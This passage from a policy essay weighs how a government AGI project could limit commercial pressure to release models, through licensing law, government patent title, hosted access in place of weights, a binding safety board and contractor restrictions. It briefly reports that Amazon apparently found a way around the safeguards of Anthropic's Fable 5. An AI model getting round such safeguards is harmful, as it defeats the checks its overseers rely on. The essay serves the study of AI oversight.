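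Withholding a model could also drive users to less careful suppliers. The Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's power over release makes open-source models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, because users expect less interference. This is a good reason to offer some public access, but a weak reason to publish a model much more dangerous than anything already available.

These benefits require different kinds of release. Software defenders can use hosted access, while some safety researchers may need to examine the weights in a secure facility. Spreading power requires several recipients, so an exclusive licence might only move the power from the government to one company. The transfer laws allow such licences, and a CRADA can guarantee one for inventions.

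### Rules that could protect a safety decision

A government that wanted to keep the safety advantages of a state project could limit commercial pressure in several ways.

| Design choice | Pressure it would reduce | Pressure that would remain | Would it need Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founding statute that puts safety review before transfer | Legal and contractual duties to seek outside users | Political pressure on the reviewers | Yes |
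| Government title by exceptional-circumstances determination | The patent owner's interest in licensing | The agency's own reasons to license | No |
| Hosted access instead of weights | Demand for copies of the model | Customers' demands for fewer restrictions | Probably not, unless the project wanted to keep the fees |
| Release of narrow models and safety methods only | Demand for visible results | Demand for the general model | Usually not |
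| Revenue paid to the Treasury | The laboratory's interest in licence income | Staff's outside opportunities and the government's interest in revenue | Yes, for patent royalties |
| Limits on contractors' deployment rights | Partners' interest in early release | Partners' interest in what their engineers learn | No |

Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, proposes a board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Congress would give the board the power to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. In the project's founding statute, Congress could also require the board's approval for licences, CRADAs and open releases.

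Under her plan, the project could not move to its next stage without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. One team would manage the risks and another would estimate them, so that nobody assessed their own work. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case without naming them. This would help a researcher who thought a profitable model was unsafe but did not want to confront a future employer.

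The statute would need to say explicitly that the board's decisions override the transfer laws and any earlier order to provide models to outsiders. Otherwise a company could argue that its existing agreement still entitled it to a licence. Congress would also have to protect the board, for example by giving members fixed terms and barring them from holding shares in AI companies. An agency could set up a similar board without legislation, but a later agency head could abolish it.

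**Government title.** An exceptional-circumstances determination would give the contractor less reason to push for a licence to a patented training method, since the contractor would no longer own the patent. But the agency could still license the method, and the determination would not affect the weights. An agency that relied on national security would also face the six-month limit. The determination would therefore take a lot of legal work for a modest gain in safety.

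A project that kept the weights could still give scientists and software defenders hosted access, but the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that it would need good monitoring. Amazon's cloud computing business had reportedly alerted officials to what they believed was a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions.

The project would also find it harder to withdraw a model that many people relied on. If hospitals used it every day, officials would have to weigh the harm of switching it off against a risk that might never materialise. Starting with few users would give the project time to find problems before a shutdown could do so much harm.

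Releasing only narrow models and safety methods is probably the easiest choice to reconcile with existing laws, because it gives a laboratory something to transfer. A contractor could tell its appraisers that it had released a chip-design model, a set of safety tests and a tool for repairing software, while the general model stayed in-house. Harris and Harris also want the project to concentrate on the narrowest tools that would serve national security, at least until researchers are confident they can control a broad superintelligence.

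Narrow releases can still be unsafe, however. A model that could only design proteins might help someone make a toxin. A safety method that made AI agents more reliable could help a careless company sell more of them. The project would have to review these releases too, although they would usually be easier to assess than a general-purpose model.

To send licensing revenue to the Treasury, Congress would have to change the statutory formulas that let laboratories keep most of their patent income. For contractor-operated laboratories, the Energy Department could do part of this itself by refusing to approve a royalty policy that paid inventors too generously. It might also be able to redirect income from licensing model weights by changing its standard contract clause.

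The money should go into the general budget, so that no single department comes to depend on it. The laboratory would also need secure funding, or it would look for commercial sponsors. Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" money, which an agency can carry over unspent from one fiscal year to the next. Congress is often reluctant to grant this because Congress then loses some control over the agency's budget.

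The Genesis Mission's sample agreements include an option under which only the government and the laboratory's operating contractor, not the outside partner, deploy the model. An AGI project could insist on that option, but a company asked to give up commercial use would probably want more money or refuse to take part. The Defense Production Act might allow the President to compel companies to accept contracts. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

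As a compromise, the government could give partners commercial rights only to older models, after an independent review and under a licence it could revoke. Partners would still press for an early decision, but the project would have more time to study a model before they could sell it. Revocation would work only if partners had hosted access to the model rather than a copy of its weights.
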